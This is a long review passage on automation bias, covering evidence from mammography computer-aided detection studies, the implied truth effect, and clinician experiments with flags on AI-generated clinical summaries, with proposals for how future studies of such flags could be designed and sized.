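Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Psychologists first described it in aviation. Its forms include missing a cancer that the software did not mark and following a wrong suggestion.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on the second form. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

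| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, not with unaided reading, so part of each gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

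A wrong rating is more persuasive than a missing flag because it gives the reader an answer to adopt. The nearest equivalent in a summary would be a green mark or a "verified" label on a false statement. This is a reason to be cautious about systems that mark reliable text as well as doubtful text.

The recent evidence is mixed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion after either an AI or another radiologist had given the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. Readers can evidently be more sceptical of a computer than of a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

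### Hundreds of thousands of mammograms

Experiments include a far higher proportion of cancers than screening clinics see, and readers may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Two American studies looked at ordinary practice instead. The first, by Fenton and colleagues, covered 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time. According to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), 32% more women were recalled with CAD and 20% more had a biopsy, with no clear improvement in finding cancer early. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers estimated that each additional cancer diagnosis due to CAD came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies.

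Radiologists were still getting used to the software in those early years. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. They linked the mammograms to cancer registries to see who had cancer within a year.

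| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 271 radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all 271 radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The first three rows show no meaningful difference. The last row is more worrying because it compares the same radiologists with and without CAD. Their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Lehman and colleagues urge caution, since this was a subgroup analysis and radiologists may have used CAD for the harder images. They also did not separate the cancers the software marked from those it missed. Neglect of unmarked cancers would explain a fall in sensitivity, but the study can't confirm that this happened.

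The software's marks were nearly all false alarms. Alberdi and colleagues cite about two marks per case and a detection rate of about 90%. With the five or so cancers per 1,000 mammograms in Lehman and colleagues' data, roughly one mark in 450 would fall on a cancer. Yet readers did not ignore the marks. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found that recalls were closely associated with marks in both cancer cases and healthy women, and that among 861 healthy women, larger marks were more likely to lead to a recall. Some of this association probably arose because the software marked the same spots that readers found suspicious.

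### Studies in which marks helped

The best evidence in favour of CAD is a randomized trial at three English centres, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). English screening normally uses two readers. The researchers assigned 31,057 women to two readers, one reader with CAD, or both methods, with most women in the last group. In that group, two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with two readers and 3.9% with one reader and CAD, so replacing the second reader with CAD led to about five more recalls per 1,000 women. No group had a single reader without CAD, so the trial could not measure how much the marks themselves added.

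In a nonrandomized American study by Gromet, single readers found a larger share of cancers with CAD than without it, with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*.

Other favourable studies used a design that could not reveal neglect of unmarked areas. As Lehman and colleagues describe it, the radiologist recorded a decision without marks, then looked at the marks and recorded another. Any change in the second decision will usually be an extra recall, so the marks appear to help. But the radiologist knew during the first reading that marks would follow. If that made the first reading less careful, the baseline was too low and the measured gain too large. A study of flags in summaries would have the same flaw if each clinician reviewed the plain text first and the flagged text straight afterwards.

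Software can also read mammograms independently instead of marking them for a person. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* summarizes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI replaced the second radiologist. Cancer detection stayed about the same and radiologists did half as many independent readings, but 38% more cases went to a joint decision. Radiologists who form an opinion before seeing any marks cannot be distracted by them.

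### Why "read it yourself first" may not work

Readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study had been told to finish their own reading before looking at the marks, but those with marks still did worse on unmarked cancers. The marks were on a paper printout beside the films, so only habit kept a reader from glancing at them early. A busy reader also has little reason to do a full search if the software will do one anyway.

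*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested whether software could enforce the order. Some participants saw the marks together with the mammogram. Others chose after reading whether to see them. A third group searched without marks, gave an answer, and then saw the marks and could change it. Critics had warned that this last arrangement gives readers a "safety net" that makes the first search careless. Participants using it nevertheless missed fewer cancers overall than with the other two arrangements, and raised no more false alarms. However, they missed 11% of the cancers the software had marked correctly, compared with 6% when the marks were there from the start.

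Participants in an experiment have to do the first search because it is their task, but a clinician could click "finished reading" on a summary after two seconds. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a stricter proposal for mammography, in which the reader documents an impression before seeing the AI's. Summary software could hide the flags until the clinician has made a first set of edits, and save those edits to show whether anyone reviewed the text. But clinicians would save little or no time if they had to read the whole note carefully before seeing the flags.

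An easier remedy is to warn people about the software's mistakes. In the experiments reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling participants about the drawbacks of CAD made no difference at first, but a stronger warning with clearer instructions reduced over-reliance. It is unclear whether such a warning would still work after a clinician had read a few hundred routine notes.

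### Why an unlabelled news story seems truer

Warnings on news stories have a similar side effect, which the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named the implied truth effect in 2020. They put warnings on some of the false headlines they showed people. People believed the labelled headlines a little less, but they rated the unlabelled ones as more accurate than a group that saw no warnings did. The effect disappeared when the researchers also labelled some true headlines as verified, presumably because people no longer took a missing label to mean that someone had checked the story.

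Readers are partly right to assume that an unflagged statement is correct. The checker from the discussion of alerts flags 85% of wrong statements and 10% of correct ones in a summary where 5% of statements are wrong. Of all statements, 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 are wrong and unflagged, and 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 are correct and unflagged. An unflagged statement therefore has a 0.9% chance of being wrong, down from 5% before the check.

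In Zhang and colleagues' test of general-knowledge answers, flags based on token entropy caught 35% of wrong statements and also marked about 17% of correct ones. If flags performed the same way here, an unflagged statement would have about a 4% chance of being wrong, hardly better than the original 5%. The two summaries would look equally reassuring on screen, so clinicians couldn't tell how much a missing flag lowers the chance of error unless someone measured it and told them.

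A checker could distinguish "checked and supported" statements from "not checked" ones, which might reduce the implied truth effect as labelling headlines "verified" did. But if the checker misread the record, a false statement would be labelled as supported, and Dratsch and colleagues' results with radiologists show how persuasive such an error can be.

### How good do flags have to be?

Flags help with some errors and may hurt with others, so the net effect depends on how many errors they cover. Let u be the share of errors that a reader finds with no flags, m the share of flagged errors found, n the share of unflagged errors found, and r the flag recall. With flags, the reader finds

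r × m + (1 − r) × n

of all errors. This is more than u when

r > (u − n) ÷ (m − n)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader finds 60% of errors without flags. With flags, the reader finds 85% of the flagged errors and 40% of the unflagged ones. The flags help only if their recall, the share of errors they mark, exceeds (0.60 − 0.40) ÷ (0.85 − 0.40) = 0.20 ÷ 0.45, or 44%. At a recall of 30%, the reader would find 53.5% of errors, fewer than without the flags.

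The formula applies when flagged and unflagged errors are equally easy to find unaided. Otherwise, the break-even recall is the loss on unflagged errors divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on flagged errors. The table uses this version with measured figures, in percentage points, where they exist.

| Figures from | Gain on marked errors | Loss on unmarked errors | Break-even recall |
|---|---|---|---|
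| Invented example | 25 | 20 | 44% |
| Vertanen and Kristensson, dictation | 11 | 11 | 50% |
| Taib and colleagues, mammography | 29 at most | 32 | 52% or more |
| Alberdi and colleagues, mammography | None (9 lower) | 18 | None |

The gain in the third row is an upper limit. If readers would also have found 71% of the cancers that the AI detected on their own, correct suggestions could add at most 29 points. In the last row, readers with marks did worse on both kinds of cancer, so no recall would have been high enough for the marks to help overall. This may be because the two groups of readers differed.

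If the dictation figures hold here, flags with RadFlag's 28% recall on one model's X-ray reports would lead readers to find about 5 percentage points fewer errors than they would without flags. SpanUQ's 55% recall would lead them to find about one point more, too little to matter. At the 88% recall of Bedi and colleagues' checker, flags would do more good than harm unless the loss on unflagged errors exceeded about seven times the gain on flagged ones. Raising recall therefore matters more than eliminating all neglect of unflagged errors, provided that this neglect doesn't grow much as readers learn to trust the flags.

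The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If unflagged errors were on average twice as harmful as flagged ones, perhaps because the confident errors that detectors miss tend to erase allergies and complications, the break-even recall in the invented example would rise from 44% to 62% (40 ÷ 65). The loss from flagging also can't exceed what a reader would have found unaided. A clinician who skims a note and would have caught only 10% of its errors can lose at most 10 percentage points, so flags are most likely to help the people who check least.

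### Checking a summary is a different task

A radiologist searches for something visible in the image, but a wrong dose in a summary looks like a right one. A clinician can read it carefully and still miss the error unless they remember the patient or open the record. Clinicians may therefore neglect unflagged text by reading every sentence but looking up only the flagged ones, which eye-tracking on the summary alone would not detect.

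Errors in summaries are also much more common than cancers in screening. Screening mammograms contain about five cancers per 1,000, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, as Kunar and colleagues point out. Bedi and colleagues' visit notes had about one unsupported sentence each, and 28% of flags were correct, compared with roughly one in 450 CAD marks. Clinicians would see correct flags several times a day, which should keep them looking at the flags but may also lead them to trust unflagged text more than radiologists trusted unmarked images.

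Flags are also easier to resolve than marks on a mammogram. A radiologist who is unsure about a mark has to call the woman back for more tests, whereas a clinician can often resolve a flag by opening the medication list. Correct flags should therefore lead to corrections more often than correct marks lead to callbacks, which would raise the gain on flagged errors and lower the break-even recall.

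Working conditions, however, probably make unmarked problems easier to overlook in a clinical note than in a mammogram. Reading the image is the radiologist's main task, and English screening programmes have a second reader to catch what the first one misses. A clinician usually reviews a note alone, between patients, and the draft reads as though it were finished. Trained readers looking for cancer overlooked unmarked ones, so a tired clinician may well overlook more in a routine note.

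## What have studies with clinicians found, and how should the next ones be designed?

Clinicians miss a large share of errors in text without flags, so flags could help a lot. The study closest to real use, by Bedi and colleagues, found only weak evidence that they do. Its three clinicians were no more likely to correct flagged unsupported sentences than unflagged ones.

### What clinicians find without flags

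Several groups have asked doctors to proofread radiology reports. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, mixed 100 reports containing errors that radiologists had made in routine work with 100 error-free ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, used 300 reports that all contained at least one error. Gertz and colleagues, as summarized in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, used 200 reports with seeded errors, which researchers insert deliberately so that they know how many there are to find.

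| Study | Readers | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gertz and colleagues | Senior radiologists | 89% |
| | Attending radiologists and residents | 80% |
| Zhou, Wei and colleagues | Senior radiologists | 78% |
| | Junior radiologists | 80% |
| | Other physicians | 66% |
| Wang and colleagues | Three radiologists with 3 to 10 years' experience | 45–67% |

The last row is lower partly because an error counted as found only if the radiologist also categorized it correctly. Most of these errors were visible in the report itself, where one part might describe a clear fracture line and another conclude that there was no definite fracture. A clinician checking a summary, by contrast, has to compare it with the record, which takes longer and gives more chances to miss something.

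Omissions were harder to find than some other errors. Radiologists in Zhou, Wei and colleagues' study found 72–75% of omissions, compared with 88–93% of wrong locations. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also concludes that missing information in AI summaries is harder to detect than hallucinations.

Reviewing an AI draft can be faster than starting from a template, though the evidence comes from a small pilot. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had three readers write reports on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard template with normal findings or a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and put one to three errors into half of them. The median time per report was 435 seconds with drafts and 573 with templates. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant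 errors with drafts and 0.38 with templates (about eight errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company.

The drafts in that pilot also had highlights, but these marked every abnormal finding, correct or not. An invented finding would therefore have a highlight, while a finding missing from the draft would not. The pilot could have compared errors with and without highlights, but Acosta and colleagues report only the total number of errors in the final reports. That total does not show whether readers caught most of the invented findings and overlooked the missing ones.

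### CARE: three clinicians and 75 reviews

Bedi and colleagues tested flags on actual AI summaries. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 documents, either visit transcripts or records of hospital stays, along with a language model's summary of each. The researchers randomly assigned each review to show flags (37 reviews) or not (38 reviews). The clinicians highlighted important sentences in the source that the summary had left out, then edited the summary. With flags on, they saw red flags in the summary and blue flags in the source.

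The percentages for omissions in the table are averages over reviews, and GPT-5 decided what counted as an omission or an unsupported sentence.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or the system flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that the system flagged | – | 56.7% |
| Omissions that only the clinician found | – | 22.3% |
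| Unsupported sentences that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The headline result is the rise from 50.4% to 79.0%, but this measure counts an omission as covered if the system flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. A clinician who opened the document and did nothing would therefore score 56.7%, more than the clinicians without flags achieved in 11 minutes of work. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not assess the quality of the final summary.

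The clinicians' own highlights are a fairer measure. They covered 60.3% of omissions with flags and 50.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement). All three clinicians covered more omissions with flags, with one rising from 70% to 71%, another from 63% to 76%, and the third from 20% to 33%.

Part of this gain may not come from the flags. Clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review both with and without flags, and GPT-5 counted 15.2% of these as omissions in each condition. They therefore seem to have found about five omissions per review either way. The percentage of omissions found could have risen because the documents with flags happened to contain fewer omissions.

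That 15.2% also raises doubts about the labels. Either the clinicians highlighted far too much, or GPT-5's criteria for an important omission were too narrow. GPT-5 labeled omissions as important with the help of a single summary written by a doctor, and another doctor might have included different information. The blue flags had a precision of only 17.7% by the same labels.

The results show no sign that clinicians neglected unflagged omissions. The system left 43.3% of omissions unflagged, and clinicians shown the flags found about half of these (22.3 ÷ 43.3), close to the 50.4% of all omissions that clinicians found without flags. Clinicians shown the flags also highlighted about 67% of the flagged omissions ((60.3 − 22.3) ÷ 56.7). This is a good result if the unflagged omissions were about as easy to find as the rest, which the researchers could check by counting how often clinicians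 without flags found those same omissions.

The red flags had less visible effect. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the unsupported sentences when flags were on and 47% when they were off. But in the reviews with flags, they changed 51% of the flagged unsupported sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones, so the flags can't explain the improvement. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch, which changes flagged and unflagged sentences alike.

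These percentages are based on small numbers. If the summaries had as many unsupported sentences as those in the benchmark, the 37 reviews with flags contained only about 40. The flags also seem to have covered fewer than half of these sentences, because the overall figure of 56% is closer to the 58% for unflagged sentences than to the 51% for flagged ones. In the benchmark, the system caught about 86% or more of the unsupported sentences in these two kinds of document.

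This may be because the clinicians worked in March and April 2026 with flags from an earlier version of the system. Bedi and colleagues could not reproduce those flags with the current version. The omission flags also covered much less in the study (56.7%) than in the benchmark (about 89%). The study therefore tested weaker flags than the paper describes, and the current ones might do better.

Of the results, the edited summaries matter most to patients. GPT-5 checked 70 of them for omissions and found that editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Evidently, people don't always add a missing sentence when they find one. No clinician scored the final summaries, and the software did not record whether people accepted or rejected each flag.

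Clinicians gave the flags moderate ratings on a five-point scale: 3.7 for the helpfulness of the red flags, 3.5 for the helpfulness of the blue flags, and 3.8 for trust in both. These clinicians had helped write the paper, so others might give lower ratings. Review time did not fall, but the task required clinicians to search the whole source for omissions, which ordinary review may not require.

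### When highlighted evidence supports a wrong answer

Showing the relevant passage of the record beside a flag makes the flag quicker to check, but an experiment suggests that such passages can also mislead doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians who treat skin conditions to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered on their own, then saw an AI's answer and the medical texts it cited, in which a separate step had highlighted the sentences relevant to the question. They judged whether each text supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answer.

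These highlights marked relevant evidence in the cited texts, whereas flags mark doubtful text in the AI's answer. To avoid favouring that answer, the researchers did not give the highlighting software the option the AI had chosen.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones. Whether they followed the AI depended strongly on whether they thought that at least one text supported it:

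| | At least one text judged supportive | None judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The second row is the worrying one, because physicians who had the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a text supported the AI's wrong one. Chanda and colleagues think texts on the right topic can look like proof even when they do not establish the answer. The equivalent in a summary would be a link from "takes warfarin" to an old note that mentions warfarin, when a later note records that the drug was stopped.

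But these results do not prove that the texts caused the mistakes. The second row covers only 48 decisions, and physicians rated the texts after seeing the AI's answer, so those already inclined to switch may have judged the texts more generously. The researchers did not test a version without texts or one without highlights, so they cannot tell how much either contributed. Some physicians may also have changed their answers simply because they had a second chance to think.

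This is a reason for flags to show the conflicting passage, not just one on the same subject. It is also a reason to test the whole display, because a flag with a link may affect clinicians differently from a flag alone.

### Choosing errors and grading their harm

A better study would measure errors in flagged and unflagged text separately, using summaries of real, de-identified records that participants can open and search. Seeding errors makes this much easier because the researchers know where every error is.

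The errors should be ones that language models make, such as a stopped drug listed as current. *ReXErr* (2024) presents a method, developed with radiologists, for creating errors like those that AI and humans commonly make in radiology reports. A similar method could produce errors in summaries.

There is no agreed mix of errors for a new study to copy. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, checked 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes and found that 23.1% of the errors were omissions. In other published audits, the share was 54–86%, a spread that Fox, Markham and colleagues say differences in method alone could produce. The new study should therefore report results for each type of error, so that a hospital can weight them by how often its own software makes each type.

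Before an experiment starts, clinicians who are not taking part in it should grade how serious each error is. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* used a scale from 0 to 5 for the harm an error could do if left uncorrected. The researchers' own opinion is not enough. In *RadMatch* (2026), every error planted in a set of radiology reports was meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists who read the reports judged 71% of the hallucinations insignificant, as an extra finding is often harmless.

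Some summaries should contain no errors. Otherwise, participants soon learn that there is always something to find, and researchers cannot measure how often people "correct" text that was right. That rate varies a lot between readers. In Zhou, Wei and colleagues' study, the false-positive rate was 13% for physicians who were not radiologists and 0–1% for radiologists.

### Three groups of clinicians

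The study would randomly assign clinicians to one of three groups, all reviewing the same summaries:

| Group | What clinicians see | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No flags | Plain summary | Shows how many errors clinicians find unaided |
| Real flags | Flags from the system under test | Shows what happens when the system is in use |
| Random flags | The same number of flags on sentences chosen at random | Shows the effect of seeing flags that carry no information |

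Comparing real flags with random ones matters because a flag can change behaviour even when it is in the wrong place. Randomly placed warnings raised accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If random flags helped clinicians as much as real ones, the benefit would come from making them more careful, and a hospital could get it without a good detector.

Each clinician should see only one kind of flag, because someone who had just worked through ten randomly flagged summaries would have good reason to ignore the real flags in the next ten. Clinicians also shouldn't see the same summary both with and without flags, because they may remember a wrong dose. Studies of images can repeat cases more safely. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times between 2020 and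 2022, first without AI results and then three times with simulated ones. But because the session without AI always came first, any effect of practice could look like an effect of the AI.

Before the main test, everyone should review some summaries without flags to show how thorough each person is. This seems necessary because one of Bedi and colleagues' clinicians found 70% of omissions unaided and another found 20%. The two groups with flags should then practice with them, so that they have formed an opinion of the flags before the test starts. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the first ten AI suggestions were all correct, which builds more trust than most real systems would, so practice summaries should contain false alarms and missed errors at the system's usual rates.

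The instructions in a study should match those the product would give its users. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers of a partly highlighted text may assume someone has checked the rest, and they recommend stating plainly in the interface that low uncertainty does not guarantee accuracy. If a study includes that message but the product does not, the study does not test the product as clinicians would use it.

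### Why the average can hide neglect

Suppose, as an invented example, that the study contains 100 seeded errors and the system flags 70 of them.

| | No flags | Real flags |
|---|---|---|
| The 70 errors that the system flags | 42 found (60%) | 57 found (81%) |
| The 30 errors that the system misses | 18 found (60%) | 9 found (30%) |
| All 100 errors | 60% | 66% |

In the bottom row, flags seem to help a little, but clinicians miss half of the unflagged errors they would have found without flags. If those nine errors include an allergy and a wrong-side procedure, the flags may have done more harm than good.

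The average also applies only to a system that flags 70% of errors. With the two separate rates, a hospital can redo the break-even calculation from the mammography discussion whenever that percentage changes.

As with the edits to code, the study has to compare the same errors with and without flags. The 60% in the plain-text group shows how hard the 30 unflagged errors are to catch when the summary has no flags at all.

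The study should report at least these four results for each group:

- **Flagged errors corrected.** The clinician has to fix the error, since noticing it does not protect the patient. In the group without flags, these are the errors that the system would have flagged.
- **Unflagged errors corrected.** These should be broken down by harm.
- **Time per summary.** The software should also record when people open the source, since that shows whether they checked a flag or guessed.
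- **Needless edits.** These are changes that remove or damage a correct statement, not changes of style.

Clinicians who do not know which group produced each summary should judge the edits. The software should also record what happened to each flag, which would show whether participants stopped looking at flags as the session went on.

### How many clinicians would it take?

Measuring neglect of unflagged errors takes many more reviews than measuring an average, because a good system leaves few of them. Bernstein and colleagues had the AI wrongly clear four of their 90 X-rays. The six radiologists together made 24 decisions on those four images per session, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

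Suppose that clinicians without flags find 60% of the errors that the system misses, and a study needs to detect a fall to 50% among those with flags. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, each group needs about 385 attempts at finding such errors if every attempt is independent. But attempts by the same person are correlated, because some clinicians are more careful than others. If each clinician meets 20 unflagged errors and the correlation between one person's attempts is 0.05, the required number is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 750 attempts, or 38 clinicians per group.

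Half the summaries could each have one flagged and one unflagged error, and the other half no errors. Each clinician would review 40 summaries, which takes almost eight hours at the 11.4 minutes per summary that Bedi and colleagues measured. Three groups would need 114 clinicians and about 870 hours in total, not counting practice. That is a lot of work, but only a little over half the time clinicians spent labelling statements for VeriFact. About ten clinicians per group might be enough to detect a loss of 20 points, which is close to the 18 points in Alberdi and colleagues' mammography study.

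In this design, half of the seeded errors have no flag, whereas Bedi and colleagues' system fails to flag only about one in eight unsupported sentences in visit notes. The researchers would therefore have to include extra errors that the system misses, then weight the results by the share of errors it actually flags. Participants might notice that many errors have no flag, but they would get no feedback during the test.

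### What seeded errors cannot show

Seeded errors are probably easier to flag than natural ones. If a researcher changes "furosemide 20 mg" to "furosemide 40 mg" by hand, the summarizing model's token probabilities for the original text don't apply to the new number, and repeated samples would mostly give the correct 20 mg and contradict the error. Errors that the model makes confidently are the hardest to imitate by hand. A study that used only seeded errors would therefore overstate the share of errors caught by flags based on the model's uncertainty.

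A better source is the model's own mistakes. Researchers could generate several hundred summaries, look for errors, and keep those that clinicians confirm. Fox and colleagues did something similar with scribe notes. AI models proposed 13,678 possible errors, which were filtered for importance, and two other models tried to refute those that passed. This left 618, and clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 they checked. But AI models searching for errors can miss the same ones as an AI checker, so clinicians should also search some of the summaries by hand.

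Errors that researchers write by hand can also be too subtle or too trivial for readers to treat as errors. On radiology reports with five to seven planted errors, the radiologists in *RadMatch* recorded an average of 4.2. They may have missed the others or decided that they were not mistakes. A pilot in which clinicians see each altered statement beside the record would identify the errors that they wouldn't correct even if they noticed them.

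As in the mammography experiments, participants also know they are in a test, and they expect errors. In Wang and colleagues' study, 4.6% of 95,582 routine reports contained an error, but every report in the radiologists' test did. Adding error-free summaries makes a test more realistic but longer. At an error rate of 4.6%, a clinician would have to read more than 400 documents to meet 20 with errors. When errors are frequent, clinicians probably find more of them unaided than they would in practice, so the test may underestimate how much flags help people who normally skim.

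Nor do participants know the patients, so they cannot spot an invented symptom from memory, as clinicians reviewing their own notes sometimes can.

A trial in routine care would avoid these problems. A hospital could switch flags on for a random half of clinicians and have reviewers compare a sample of drafts and signed notes with the records. Bedi and colleagues name a prospective study of this kind as their next step, to measure the quality of corrections, the burden of false alarms, and over-reliance. The trial would have to rely on errors the AI makes on its own, because planting errors in live notes would put patients at risk.

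Unflagged errors are rare in routine notes, however. If a visit note has about 1.2 unsupported sentences and one in eight of them is unflagged, it contains about 0.15 unflagged errors on average. Collecting 385 unflagged errors would take roughly 2,600 notes per group, or more than 500 hours of checking at 12 minutes a note, before allowing for differences between clinicians. A seeded-error study can measure neglect with far fewer notes, and a trial in routine care could then test whether flags make signed notes more accurate.
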